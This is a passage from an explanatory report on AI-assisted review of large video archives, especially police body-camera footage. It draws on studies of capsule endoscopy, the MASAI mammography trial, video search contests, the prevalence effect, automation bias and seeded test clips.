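Of the top 25 clips, 15 (60 percent) were high priority, 3.3 times the rate in the whole sample. Because 25 clips is a small group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 41 to 77 percent, which would put the improvement between 2.3 and 4.3 times. The high-priority labels come from one annotator, but annotator B's labels give a similar result, with clips worth reviewing four times as common in the top 25 as in the whole sample.

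The gain is much smaller when measured over the whole list. A randomly chosen relevant clip has a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one about 68 percent of the time, whichever annotator's labels are used. This probability is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. It would be 50 percent for a random order and 100 percent for a perfect one.

An AUC of 68 percent is good enough for ordering clips, because a reviewer who starts at the top only needs relevant clips to be more common there, and will just see a badly placed clip later. By annotator B's standard, a reviewer would find a relevant clip about once in every 8.5 clips when working in random order, and once in every 3.4 in the top fifth of the list.

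A filter works only if nearly all the relevant clips score above a single cutoff, because nobody watches the clips below it. OmniEye's scores for relevant and irrelevant clips overlap far too much for that. Annotator A wanted 147 of the clips the model called "Boring", or 44 percent of that category, including 42 of the 90 clips she gave high priority. A low rating is therefore a poor reason to skip a clip. The model's most urgent category, "Must absolutely watch", was more dependable. Annotator A marked all 15 of its clips and annotator B marked nine, so a high rating is a fairly good reason to watch a clip.

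A ranking acts as a filter if reviewers run out of time before the end of the list. The first 100 clips contained 43 of annotator A's 90 high-priority clips and about 29 of annotator B's 59, so a reviewer who stopped there would have watched a fifth of the sample and found about half of the clips that either annotator marked high-priority. If the department's other recordings are like those in the sample, all 90,000 would run for about 10,800 hours. Watching the top fifth would take one person more than a year, and about half of the high-priority clips would still be unwatched, even though the software had not rejected them.

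These results come from one department and one model. The department's restrictions and limited computing power kept the researchers from comparing OmniEye with other systems. They also ran the model at full precision on two data-centre graphics cards, so the results don't cover the compressed version that fits on a cheaper 16-gigabyte card. In a separate test, OmniEye's search agent filled in an eight-question review form for each of two recordings, and all 16 answers cited specific clips with timestamps. This shows that the citation software works, but not that the answers were correct.

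### Questions about long recordings

The police tests used short clips or recordings. Researchers building AI assistants for wearable cameras have tested models on longer ones. *EgoLife* introduces questions about people's daily lives, such as "Where are the scissors, and who used them last?" *TeleEgo* (2025) uses 3,291 questions about scripted scenes filmed with wearable cameras to test memory, understanding and the ability to combine information from different moments.

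To answer the question about the scissors in *EgoLife*, a model has to find only one moment in a long recording, so it could be correct even if its recall over all uses of the scissors were very low. Another question, about how much water the wearer drank that day, is closer to an archive search because each missed drink makes the total wrong.

The scissors question also assumes that the scissors appear somewhere. A police supervisor who asks whether any officer drew a weapon during a shift will usually be searching footage in which nobody did. To test that kind of search, a benchmark needs many long recordings without the event, to measure how often a model reports something that never happened. It also needs a complete list of the events that did occur. People have to watch all the footage to make that list, which is probably why most tests of this kind are small or use short clips.

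### What the scores leave out

Test footage usually contains far more action than an archive does. In *BodyCam-VQA*, Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026) tested methods of describing police video on 359 one-minute clips from high-action videos published by the Chicago office that investigates complaints against the police. That is a reasonable choice for testing descriptions, since uneventful footage gives a model little to describe. The public footage in EgoPolice and UKBWV-27 probably has a similar bias, because police and news outlets seldom publish routine patrols.

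F1 depends on the base rate, as precision does. The model in the worked example has an F1 of 87 if one clip in ten is relevant, but only 8 if one in a thousand is. A score of 63.1 on selected footage therefore doesn't predict the score on an archive. The error rates may also change, sometimes for the better. Much of an ordinary archive shows empty streets and car interiors, which should be easier for a model to rule out than the confused moments around an arrest.

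Random samples like Rochester's, by contrast, can contain too few rare events to measure recall. If an officer draws a weapon in one clip out of 1,000, a random sample of 500 will probably contain no such clip. To measure recall for drawn weapons to within about 10 percentage points, a department would need around 80 examples if true recall were 70 percent. Finding them at random would mean watching 80,000 clips, or about 670 hours. Sampling suspicious clips more heavily and then correcting for this, as in the weighted audit described earlier, would take less viewing. Keita and colleagues suggest a design of this kind for future work, with equal numbers from each of the model's categories.

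These benchmarks also score the model without the person who would use its output. Mustafa and Husain didn't measure how long people would take to check the reported events, or how many errors they would notice. But what a score means in practice can depend on whether a person reviews the output. The hybrid's correct events had an average intersection over union of 0.44, which is equivalent to reporting a 20-second event as starting and ending about eight seconds late. A reviewer who starts the video a little early would hardly be troubled, but software that automatically extracted the reported stretch as evidence would lose the first eight seconds of the event.

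Most scores weight every miss equally. If an archive contains 95 routine searches and five Taser uses, a system that finds all the searches but none of the Taser uses has a recall of 95 percent, while one that finds 70 searches and all five Taser uses has a recall of 75 percent. If a missed search costs $250 and a missed Taser use costs $25,000, a buyer who compared only overall recall would choose the first system, even though its misses cost $125,000 and the second's cost $6,250.

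Different errors also harm different people. Mustafa and Husain point out that a suspect suffers most if software reports aggression that didn't happen or attributes someone else's threat to them, while an officer suffers if it reports force that wasn't used. If the software misses real force, the person subjected to that force is probably harmed most, and may not have a copy of the footage.

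## Experiments in which people search with machine help

To find out whether a person and a machine search better together than apart, researchers have to test the person, the machine and the pair on the same material. Worring and colleagues observe that researchers have established ways to benchmark AI, but not to evaluate human–AI teams that analyse large multimedia collections. Much of the useful evidence comes from medicine, where doctors already search long recordings and large sets of images for rare findings, and some comes from a yearly video search contest.

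### Capsule endoscopy

In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a pill-sized camera that films the small bowel as it passes through. Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding*, tested software called ProScan on 133 patients at 14 European centres. ProScan examines the whole video and hides the frames it classes as normal. On average, this reduced a video from 28,810 images to 1,199. This is the filter arrangement, since the doctor sees only the remaining images, with suspected lesions in blue boxes.

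Two doctors read each patient's video. One, at the patient's own hospital, watched the full version at 10 frames a second. The other, at a different hospital and unaware of the first result, watched only the shortened version at 2 to 5 frames a second. All the readers had read at least 500 capsule videos. A panel of five experts compared the two readings and settled disagreements. The study's main measure was *diagnostic yield*, the share of patients in whom the reader found a lesion that could explain the bleeding.

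| | Full video | Shortened video |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading time, small bowel | 33.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Diagnostic yield | 83 of 133 patients (62.4%) | 98 of 133 patients (73.7%) |
| Patients whose lesions the reader missed | 22 | 7 |
| Lesions found, out of 364 | 236 | 320 |
| Lesions missed | 128 | 44 |

Doctors using the software missed 44 lesions. The software had hidden only two of these, a growth of blood vessels and a red spot. The other 42 appeared in the shortened video, so checking only the hidden frames would have found less than 5 percent of the misses.

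The doctors still caught a larger share of the lesions in the shortened videos (320 of 362, or 88 percent) than in the full videos (65 percent). The earlier calculation for serial reading used a fixed catch rate of 70 percent, so adding a filter could only reduce how many clips a person found. Here the doctors' catch rate seems to have risen by far more than the filter lost. The assisted readers had less video, a slower playback speed and boxes around the suspected lesions, so we can't tell from the study which of these helped most.

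Assistance mainly improved the detection of less serious lesions. Assisted readers found lesions with high bleeding potential in 58 patients, and standard readers found them in 55. The difference is small enough that assisted reading could still be slightly worse for these lesions. All seven patients whom the assisted readers missed had such a lesion. Spada and colleagues acknowledge that doctors now consider some of the milder lesions, such as red spots, clinically irrelevant. They did not measure whether the extra findings improved patients' health. The manufacturer supplied the system, and several of the researchers had received travel support or fees from its distributor.

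The total of 364 lesions includes only those found in at least one of the two readings, so it leaves out any that both missed. The assisted readers found 192 of the 236 lesions that the standard readers found, or 81 percent. If they also found 81 percent of all lesions, the 320 they found would imply a true total of about 393, with about 29 missed in both readings. The true total is probably higher, because two doctors are likely to overlook the same faint lesions. A video team can make the same estimate when two people search the same footage independently.

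ProScan's reported recall of 99.5 percent has a similar weakness, because many of the 364 lesions were found only by doctors who viewed what the software selected. A fairer test uses the 236 lesions that doctors found in the full videos. ProScan kept 234 of them, or 99.2 percent, which is still far better than any of the police video systems described earlier.

Later studies also found that assistance saved time, but by very different amounts. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* tested a capsule with a camera at each end on 242 patients at two UK centres. Assistance cut reading time from 38.1 to 18.3 minutes. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was about the same (95.3 percent with assistance and 96.5 percent without), but assisted readers raised far fewer false alarms. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* tested an open-source model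 that drew boxes around suspected lesions in 249 older recordings. Readers found 98.8 percent of lesions with the boxes and 86.4 percent without, but reading time fell less, from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes. The review *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes an international study by Saraiva and colleagues in which assisted reading took 203 seconds on average and detected 96.1 percent of lesions, compared with 76.3 percent for conventional reading.

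Capsule videos are easier to filter than most archives because they all show the same organ, and ProScan's developers trained it on 158,235 images of that organ. Most of the videos also contained something relevant, since 105 of the 133 patients had a lesion. A police supervisor who opens a random recording usually can't expect to find anything relevant.

### The Video Browser Showdown

The Video Browser Showdown is an annual live contest in which teams race to find scenes in a large, varied video collection. *Results of the 2025 Video Browser Showdown* (Rossetto, Schoeffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the 14th edition, held in Nara, Japan, with 17 teams and 37 participants. The collection had nearly 4,000 hours of video, of which about 3,800 came from Vimeo, 100 from gynaecological operations and 28 from short underwater recordings. At 5 megabits a second, the collection would take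 up a little under 1 percent of a petabyte.

In a *known-item* task, participants have to find one particular scene. They have five minutes if they see the scene playing in a loop, and seven if they get a written description. Judges add details to the description after one and two minutes, to imitate someone gradually remembering more. In a version introduced in 2025, participants could ask questions of judges who had watched the scene. In *ad-hoc* tasks, participants have five minutes to find as many scenes as possible that match a short description. In other tasks, they answer a question about a video, such as how many cups of sour cream some people received. Nobody had labelled the whole collection beforehand, so judges checked many of the answers during the contest.

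The developers operated their own systems in an expert session, and then people who had never seen the systems used them in a novice session. According to the Video Browser Showdown website, participants could solve all the tasks, most of them very quickly. The contest's *Hall of Fame* lists NII-UIT as the winner of both the overall prize and the prize for experts. VEAGLE, which uses eye tracking, was the best system for novices but came eighth overall. A department choosing software for its own staff therefore has reason to be wary of developers' results. The contest can't show how much expertise helps, because the novices had different tasks and searched only the Vimeo videos.

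The contest did not rank fully automatic systems separately in its 2025 results or its 2026 list of winners. Its 2027 participation rules allow teams to use any automatic search alongside interactive search. An entry's score therefore measures how well a person and software search together.

Some of the same organisers set up a contest in 2025 with separate automatic and interactive tracks. Rossetto, Awad and colleagues (2025) report the results of the automatic track, which used 1,000 hours of video, in *Overview of the 1st International Workshop on Interactive Video Search and Exploration*. Two of the five teams found all ten described scenes and usually ranked them first. Answering questions was harder, and no team got more than seven out of ten right. All the teams failed to give a radio station's call sign, identify a small flag that appeared briefly, or count the aerial shots in a video,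 even though most had found the right video. The teams had the questions in advance, so their scores aren't comparable with the scores of people working against a five-minute limit.

*Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* comes closer to a direct comparison. It tests AI agents on 81 tasks from the 2024 to 2026 contests, under the original time limits, and compares them with the three best expert runs from each year. The agents used the search software that helped its developers win in 2026.

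- *Finding a described scene.* Each of three agent runs solved nine of the 11 tasks, often faster than the experts. The agents also submitted 59 wrong answers, while the experts submitted 10.
- *Finding many matching scenes.* The agents equalled or beat the best expert in eight of 13 tasks. In a five-minute run, they could inspect more than 300 scenes.
- *Answering questions.* The agents, using descriptions written by a model, answered 11 or 12 of 16 questions correctly, and the experts answered 12 to 14.
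- *Finding a scene shown on screen.* The agents came close to the experts on the Vimeo collection but did much worse on underwater video and solved none of the surgical tasks.

The agents received a written description of each scene that the human participants had watched, so they may have lacked details that the experts could use. They also had the complete description from the start, and the time spent writing it didn't count. The researchers therefore call the comparison indicative. Even so, it suggests that software can now do much of the querying and browsing that used to need an expert.

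A person could add more by checking the results. Many of the agents' wrong answers in the ad-hoc tasks were near-matches that lacked one required detail. Judges had marked 552 submissions as right and 169 as wrong. A second agent, which looked for evidence against each match, rejected 56 of the wrong submissions and 27 of the right ones. Removing these submissions would have raised precision from 77 to 82 percent and left 113 wrong answers for a person to catch.

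A person checking results couldn't have fixed most of the failures on underwater and surgical video, because in 146 of the 154 failed runs the right scene never appeared among the candidates. Both collections contain many scenes that look alike. An archive with thousands of similar traffic stops may resemble them more than it resembles Vimeo. If so, a search agent would need better leads than a description of what the scene looks like.

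The contest also differs from an archive search in what counts as success. In a known-item task, the scene is always in the collection, and the search ends when someone finds it. The ad-hoc tasks are closer to a search for every use of force, but their scores don't measure recall, because only one scene per video counts and nobody knows how many relevant scenes the collection contains.

### The MASAI mammography trial

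The Swedish MASAI trial tested machine triage in breast cancer screening. It is the strongest test described here because it randomly assigned more than 100,000 women and counted the cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

In half of the trial, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard in Sweden. In the other half, software first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The scores affected how much human attention each examination received, but a radiologist still read every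 one.

The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that using the software cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false positives. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had been less conclusive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical work, gives the rates at that stage as 6.1 and 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

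The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group with AI and 1.76 in the other, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The 12 percent reduction could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the rate with AI was no more than 20 percent higher, and it did.

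Counting interval cancers as misses makes it possible to calculate recall without estimating the misses from an audit sample. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports recall of 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose X-rays are harder to read, recall was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

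About two-thirds of the overall rise in recall came from finding more cancers, and the rest from fewer interval cancers. With AI, the radiologists found about 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. The cancer-prevention paper views the extra detections favourably because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. AJMC (2026) lists other limitations, including that the trial covered only one country and one screening round, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

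The MASAI trial supports using a model's score to decide which cases get a second reader, even when only a few in a thousand are relevant. A video team could do the same with its flagged clips. But the trial tested the scores together with the marks on the images, so it can't show how much the scores contributed on their own.

Research on mammography suggests that people who leave low-scoring material unwatched would miss some of what they are looking for. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the older version of a mammography model gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If the radiologists had read only the top-scoring examinations, they would have missed about one in eight of those cancers. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5 percent of them, but it did no better on interval cancers,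 which are diagnosed between screenings. It gave its top score to 44.5 percent of those, compared with 45.0 percent for the older version.

A design that keeps one human reader for every case can save at most half the work of double reading. That is valuable in a hospital but of little use for a petabyte of video, which no team could watch even once. Video archives also have no equivalent of interval cancers. A missed cancer is usually discovered within a few years, but a missed recording of an assault may never be, especially if the victim doesn't complain or the department soon deletes the footage.

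Other trials kept both radiologists and added the software as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists didn't see the software's results. Any case the software scored high enough went to a joint discussion, even if both radiologists had cleared it. This worked better than conventional reading, as theory predicts for parallel reading, but it saves no time on the initial reading.

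### Do combinations beat the better partner?

The medical studies mostly compared assisted doctors with unassisted ones. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used a harder test, comparing each combination with the person or the machine alone, whichever did better. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74 that reported results for the person, the machine and the combination. These papers described 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 comparisons.

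To combine accuracy, error rates and quality ratings, they converted each comparison to *Hedges' g*, which is essentially

g = (average with the combination − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
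| Combination against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where people alone did better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with AI, but the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. In the same experiment, people classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule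 the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages can't predict how a particular video system will perform. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task in advance, which is closer to how triage works. Their average effect was slightly positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether the true effect is positive or negative. The experiments also predate the vision-language models in current video systems.

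Newer reviews of medical imaging are more favourable. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested machine assistance in randomised trials. This is compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' findings, because trials comparing assisted doctors with unassisted ones can't show whether the machine would have done better alone.

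For a large archive, relying on the better of the person or the model alone may not be a realistic alternative to combining them. Vaccaro and colleagues included only tasks that people and machines could each do alone, but nobody can watch a petabyte of video alone. In the worked example, the model filters the clips and a person checks the ones it flags. Together they find 630 relevant clips, fewer than the 900 the model flags or the 700 the person would find by watching everything, so an experiment that measured only recall would count the combination as a failure.

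But the combination needs only 174 hours of viewing. If the person spent those hours watching clips at random, they would see about 21 relevant ones and recognise about 15. The combination finds 42 times as many. Most of the clips the model flags are irrelevant, so an investigator couldn't use its list as evidence without checking it. An organisation should compare the combination with what its staff could find in the same number of hours, unless its archive is small enough to watch in full or its model is accurate enough to use without review.

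## How reviewers miss rare items and over-trust the machine

So far, the worked example has used a fixed catch rate of 70 percent for reviewers. In practice, the rate depends on how often relevant items turn up, how long the reviewer has been watching and what the machine has already indicated. Psychologists have studied all three, mostly with still images such as mammograms and X-rays of luggage.

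### The prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses is called the *prevalence effect*. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner on pictures without one.

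Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 percent of the cases in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The radiologists knew that the later reading was an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference. But Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

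*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one (Hedges' g of −1.80), but rarity had no significant effect on how well they could tell targets from other items. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean that some weaker results went unpublished. Professionals did not differ reliably from other participants.

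If reviewers mainly demand too much evidence, lowering that standard adds fairly little work. In the worked example, accepting another 1 percent of the irrelevant flagged clips would give a colleague 200 more clips to check, which takes less than two hours.

The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. When nearly every correct answer is "nothing there", this feedback keeps reminding them how rare targets are. This may explain why Pesenti and colleagues, who gave no feedback in their galaxy experiment, found the opposite of the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a test with moving road scenes in which the prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. Archive reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so some laboratory studies probably overstate how much rarity affects these reviewers.

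### How filtering changes what reviewers catch

In the million-clip example, filtering raises the share of relevant clips from 0.1 percent to 4.3 percent. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for 78 prohibited items. Players found 27 percent of the items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time and 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

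If reviewers had the same catch rates as the phone game's players, someone who watched the whole archive would find 270 of the 1,000 relevant clips, while someone who watched only the flagged clips would find 828 of the 900 among them. With a fixed catch rate of 70 percent, the numbers were 700 and 630, so the prevalence effect could reverse the comparison. The game figures are only a rough guide, because the players aren't investigators. Irrelevant clips that a model flags also tend to look more like relevant ones, which makes them harder to dismiss.

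Some kinds of event can still be very rare in a filtered list. If 20 of the 900 relevant flagged clips show a drawn weapon, weapons appear in fewer than one flagged clip in a thousand. A reviewer who sees plenty of shoving and handcuffing may still be poorly prepared to spot a pistol. A separate search for weapons, with its own list, would make them more common among the clips the reviewer sees.

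Filtering also lowers the share of relevant clips in the unflagged footage to about 0.01 percent, a tenth of the archive's original rate. Someone auditing a sample of that footage is therefore working in the conditions where people miss the largest share of relevant clips. If the auditor caught only 27 percent of the relevant clips, the earlier audit would need about 48,000 clips instead of 13,000, or 401 hours of viewing, to support the same claim.

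### Attention over a long watch

Psychologists call a decline in detection over a long watch the *vigilance decrement*. In the usual experiment, people monitor a display or a series of sounds for an occasional signal. According to Evans and colleagues, the main difficulty is that attention fluctuates, so a signal can come and go unnoticed. People also miss more signals when signals are infrequent.

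*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that radiologists' images, unlike those in these experiments, stay on the screen until the radiologist decides to move on. Video falls between the two, because a reviewer can pause and replay a clip, but only after noticing something worth replaying. A reviewer who glances away can miss a pistol that is visible for two seconds, and at four times normal speed it is on the screen for only half a second. Vigilance research therefore applies better to continuous playback than to a page of still images.

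The fatigue curve in Zhang and colleagues' study came from simulated reviewers, so it doesn't establish that every real reviewer gets steadily worse through a shift. To set a sensible shift length, an organisation needs measurements from its own reviewers.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

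| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the whole image and were supposed to judge it themselves. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestions were wrong. The drop may be larger or smaller in real work, because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose how often they would be wrong.

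In triage, the model's most dangerous error is failing to flag something, because a wrong flag is at least visible to the reviewer. Over-trusting the absence of a flag therefore matters more than over-trusting a flag. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reviews earlier experiments in which software marked suspicious areas on mammograms. People found more cancers when the marks were right. When a cancer had no mark, or the mark was in the wrong place, they missed many more than people who worked without the software.

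Merely expecting help can make people search less. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers examined an image before seeing the software's marks. In that first look, they covered less of the image than readers who had no software. Video reviewers could also search less if they treat the model as a "safety net" and assume it would have flagged anything important.

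The order of a list can bias people too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the candidates from a fingerprint search before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top, even though the order was random.

Drew and colleagues studied rarity and over-trust together by having people search for a letter T among Ls with help from software cues, and varying how common the T was. As Kunar reports, wrong cues did more harm when targets were rare. If the same holds for video, filtering should help reviewers of the flagged list both by making relevant clips more common and by making the machine's errors less harmful. The problems of rarity and over-trust both get worse in the unflagged footage, because relevant clips are extremely rare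 there and the lack of a flag suggests to the auditor that each clip is empty.

### What police officers said about an AI tool

In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) tested MRVS, a tool that looks for events in video from patrol robots. Nine police professionals from five departments, all with at least five years' experience, tried it in their offices. They located a reported fight, checked alerts from a patrol shift and searched for people or vehicles from witness descriptions. Sessions lasted 75 to 120 minutes, including an introduction and an interview.

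The tool's recall was 66 percent and its precision 47 percent, averaged over day and night footage. Participants noticed that it often missed events that were small, brief, badly lit or near the edge of the picture. They treated alerts as useful starting points rather than complete coverage, and said people still had to review subtle incidents. All nine felt the tool greatly reduced their work compared with reviewing everything by hand.

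The officers' views are sensible and come from using the tool. But Zhou and colleagues analysed interviews and didn't report how many events each officer missed, with or without MRVS. An officer who says unflagged footage needs checking may still leave it unwatched with six more recordings to finish before the shift ends.

Some of the comments suggest how over-trust could develop. One detective said of the model's confidence ratings that "if it's high, I can rely more on the detection and just validate". The model rates its own confidence, and the researchers cite other work for the idea that such ratings are reasonably reliable. Six officers liked being able to dismiss many false alarms at a glance from a still image. The software picks the frame with the most distinct objects, which may not show the event, so an officer could dismiss a correct alert without seeing what caused it.

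The test footage also made the tool look more useful than it would on an ordinary patrol. Twenty-two actors staged the events, and 32 percent of the segments contained one. Judging from the published figures, the tool wrongly flagged about a third of ordinary segments, and almost half of its alerts in the two-hour trial were correct. If only one segment in a thousand contained an event, about one alert in 500 would be correct. Officers who had dismissed several hundred false alerts in a row might treat the next one very differently from officers in the trial.

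### Seeded test clips

A *seeded test clip* is a clip with a known answer, mixed into a reviewer's ordinary work. Airports in many countries use a similar method, Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. The method is used mainly to train and monitor screeners, and in the United States those whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain.

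Seeding can also reduce the prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a T among L shapes. A T appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary trials, and students got no feedback on them. About half the students also did a version with 50 extra trials scattered among the ordinary ones, all containing a T and followed by feedback. The others got their 50 extra trials in one block, and half of those trials contained a T. With the extra trials, both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. They also took slightly longer to decide that no T was present, 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

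Further experiments showed that people mainly got better at finding targets that resembled the seeded ones. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials drew people's gaze towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from feedback alone. A police department that seeds only well-lit handcuffing clips may therefore do little to help its reviewers find a dark pistol.

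The finding that feedback makes the prevalence effect worse applies to constant feedback, which confirms hundreds of correct "nothing there" answers. Feedback on seeded clips mostly reminds reviewers that targets exist, so a team can give feedback on those clips but not on ordinary ones.

Seeding would add a modest amount of viewing time. The team would need about 1,320 seeded clips to raise the share of relevant clips in the flagged list from 4.3 to 10 percent, which would add 11 hours to the existing 174. The audit of 13,000 unflagged clips would need about 1,440 seeded clips to reach 10 percent, which would add 12 hours to the existing 109.

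*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues on ways to reduce the prevalence effect. Making people answer more slowly or search in pairs didn't help. Bursts of common targets with feedback did, but they also produced more false alarms. The benefit can outlast the burst. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave screeners five sets of X-rayed bags, with threats common only in the fourth. The screeners' better detection carried over to the fifth set, where threats were rare again, as Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve recall over having two people screen each case, so it is no reason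 to drop a second reader where the organisation can afford one.

Seeding measures how well reviewers detect rare items, even if it doesn't improve their detection. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 seeded clips, the true catch rate is probably between 60 and 78 percent. If they catch 14 of 20, the range is 48 to 85 percent, which is far too wide for judging an individual. The radiologists in the hospital study never reported recognising an inserted case. Each case had a fictitious name and number, and radiologists learned it was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. A police version would need a similar check at that step to keep seeded clips out of real case files.

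### Judging first, warnings and explanations

Reviewers can judge a clip before they see the machine's output. Kunar tested this with students who searched mammograms, 10 percent of which showed a cancer. In her first experiment, 20 students searched 1,000 images in each condition. The software marked 60 of the 100 cancers, marked the wrong place on 20 images and left 20 cancers unmarked. When students could choose whether to see the marks after their own search, they chose to see them in 34 percent of trials. In a second experiment, the marks always appeared after the first search, and students missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks appeared from the start, without raising more false alarms.

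Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer reduces over-trust but doesn't remove it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people judged medical images before and after seeing an AI's yes-or-no answer and a heatmap, which colours the areas that influenced the answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The organisation should therefore save each reviewer's first answer, so that a correct "yes" isn't lost if the reviewer changes it.

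In triage, it is harder to have reviewers judge a clip before they know the machine's result, because the clip's presence in the flagged list already reveals it. Mixing flagged and unflagged clips in one queue, as recommended earlier for audits, solves this. It also makes relevant clips more common than they would be in a queue of unflagged clips alone.

Warnings about the machine's faults have had mixed results. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) reports that people who knew about the software's drawbacks relied on it less and still benefited from it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified images of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on images that were 60 percent dark. People misclassified 4 percent of those images without AI, 35 percent with AI and no warning,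 and 32 percent with AI and a warning. The warning therefore made little difference while people were receiving the bad advice.

A later phase tested how much of the AI's bias people had picked up. On the same kind of image, the error rate was 24 percent for people who had received no warning and 15 percent for those who had, compared with 6 percent for the group that had never had AI help. A reviewer who has worked with a model for months may have learned to overlook the same things the model misses, so the safest auditor is someone who hasn't spent that time with its output.

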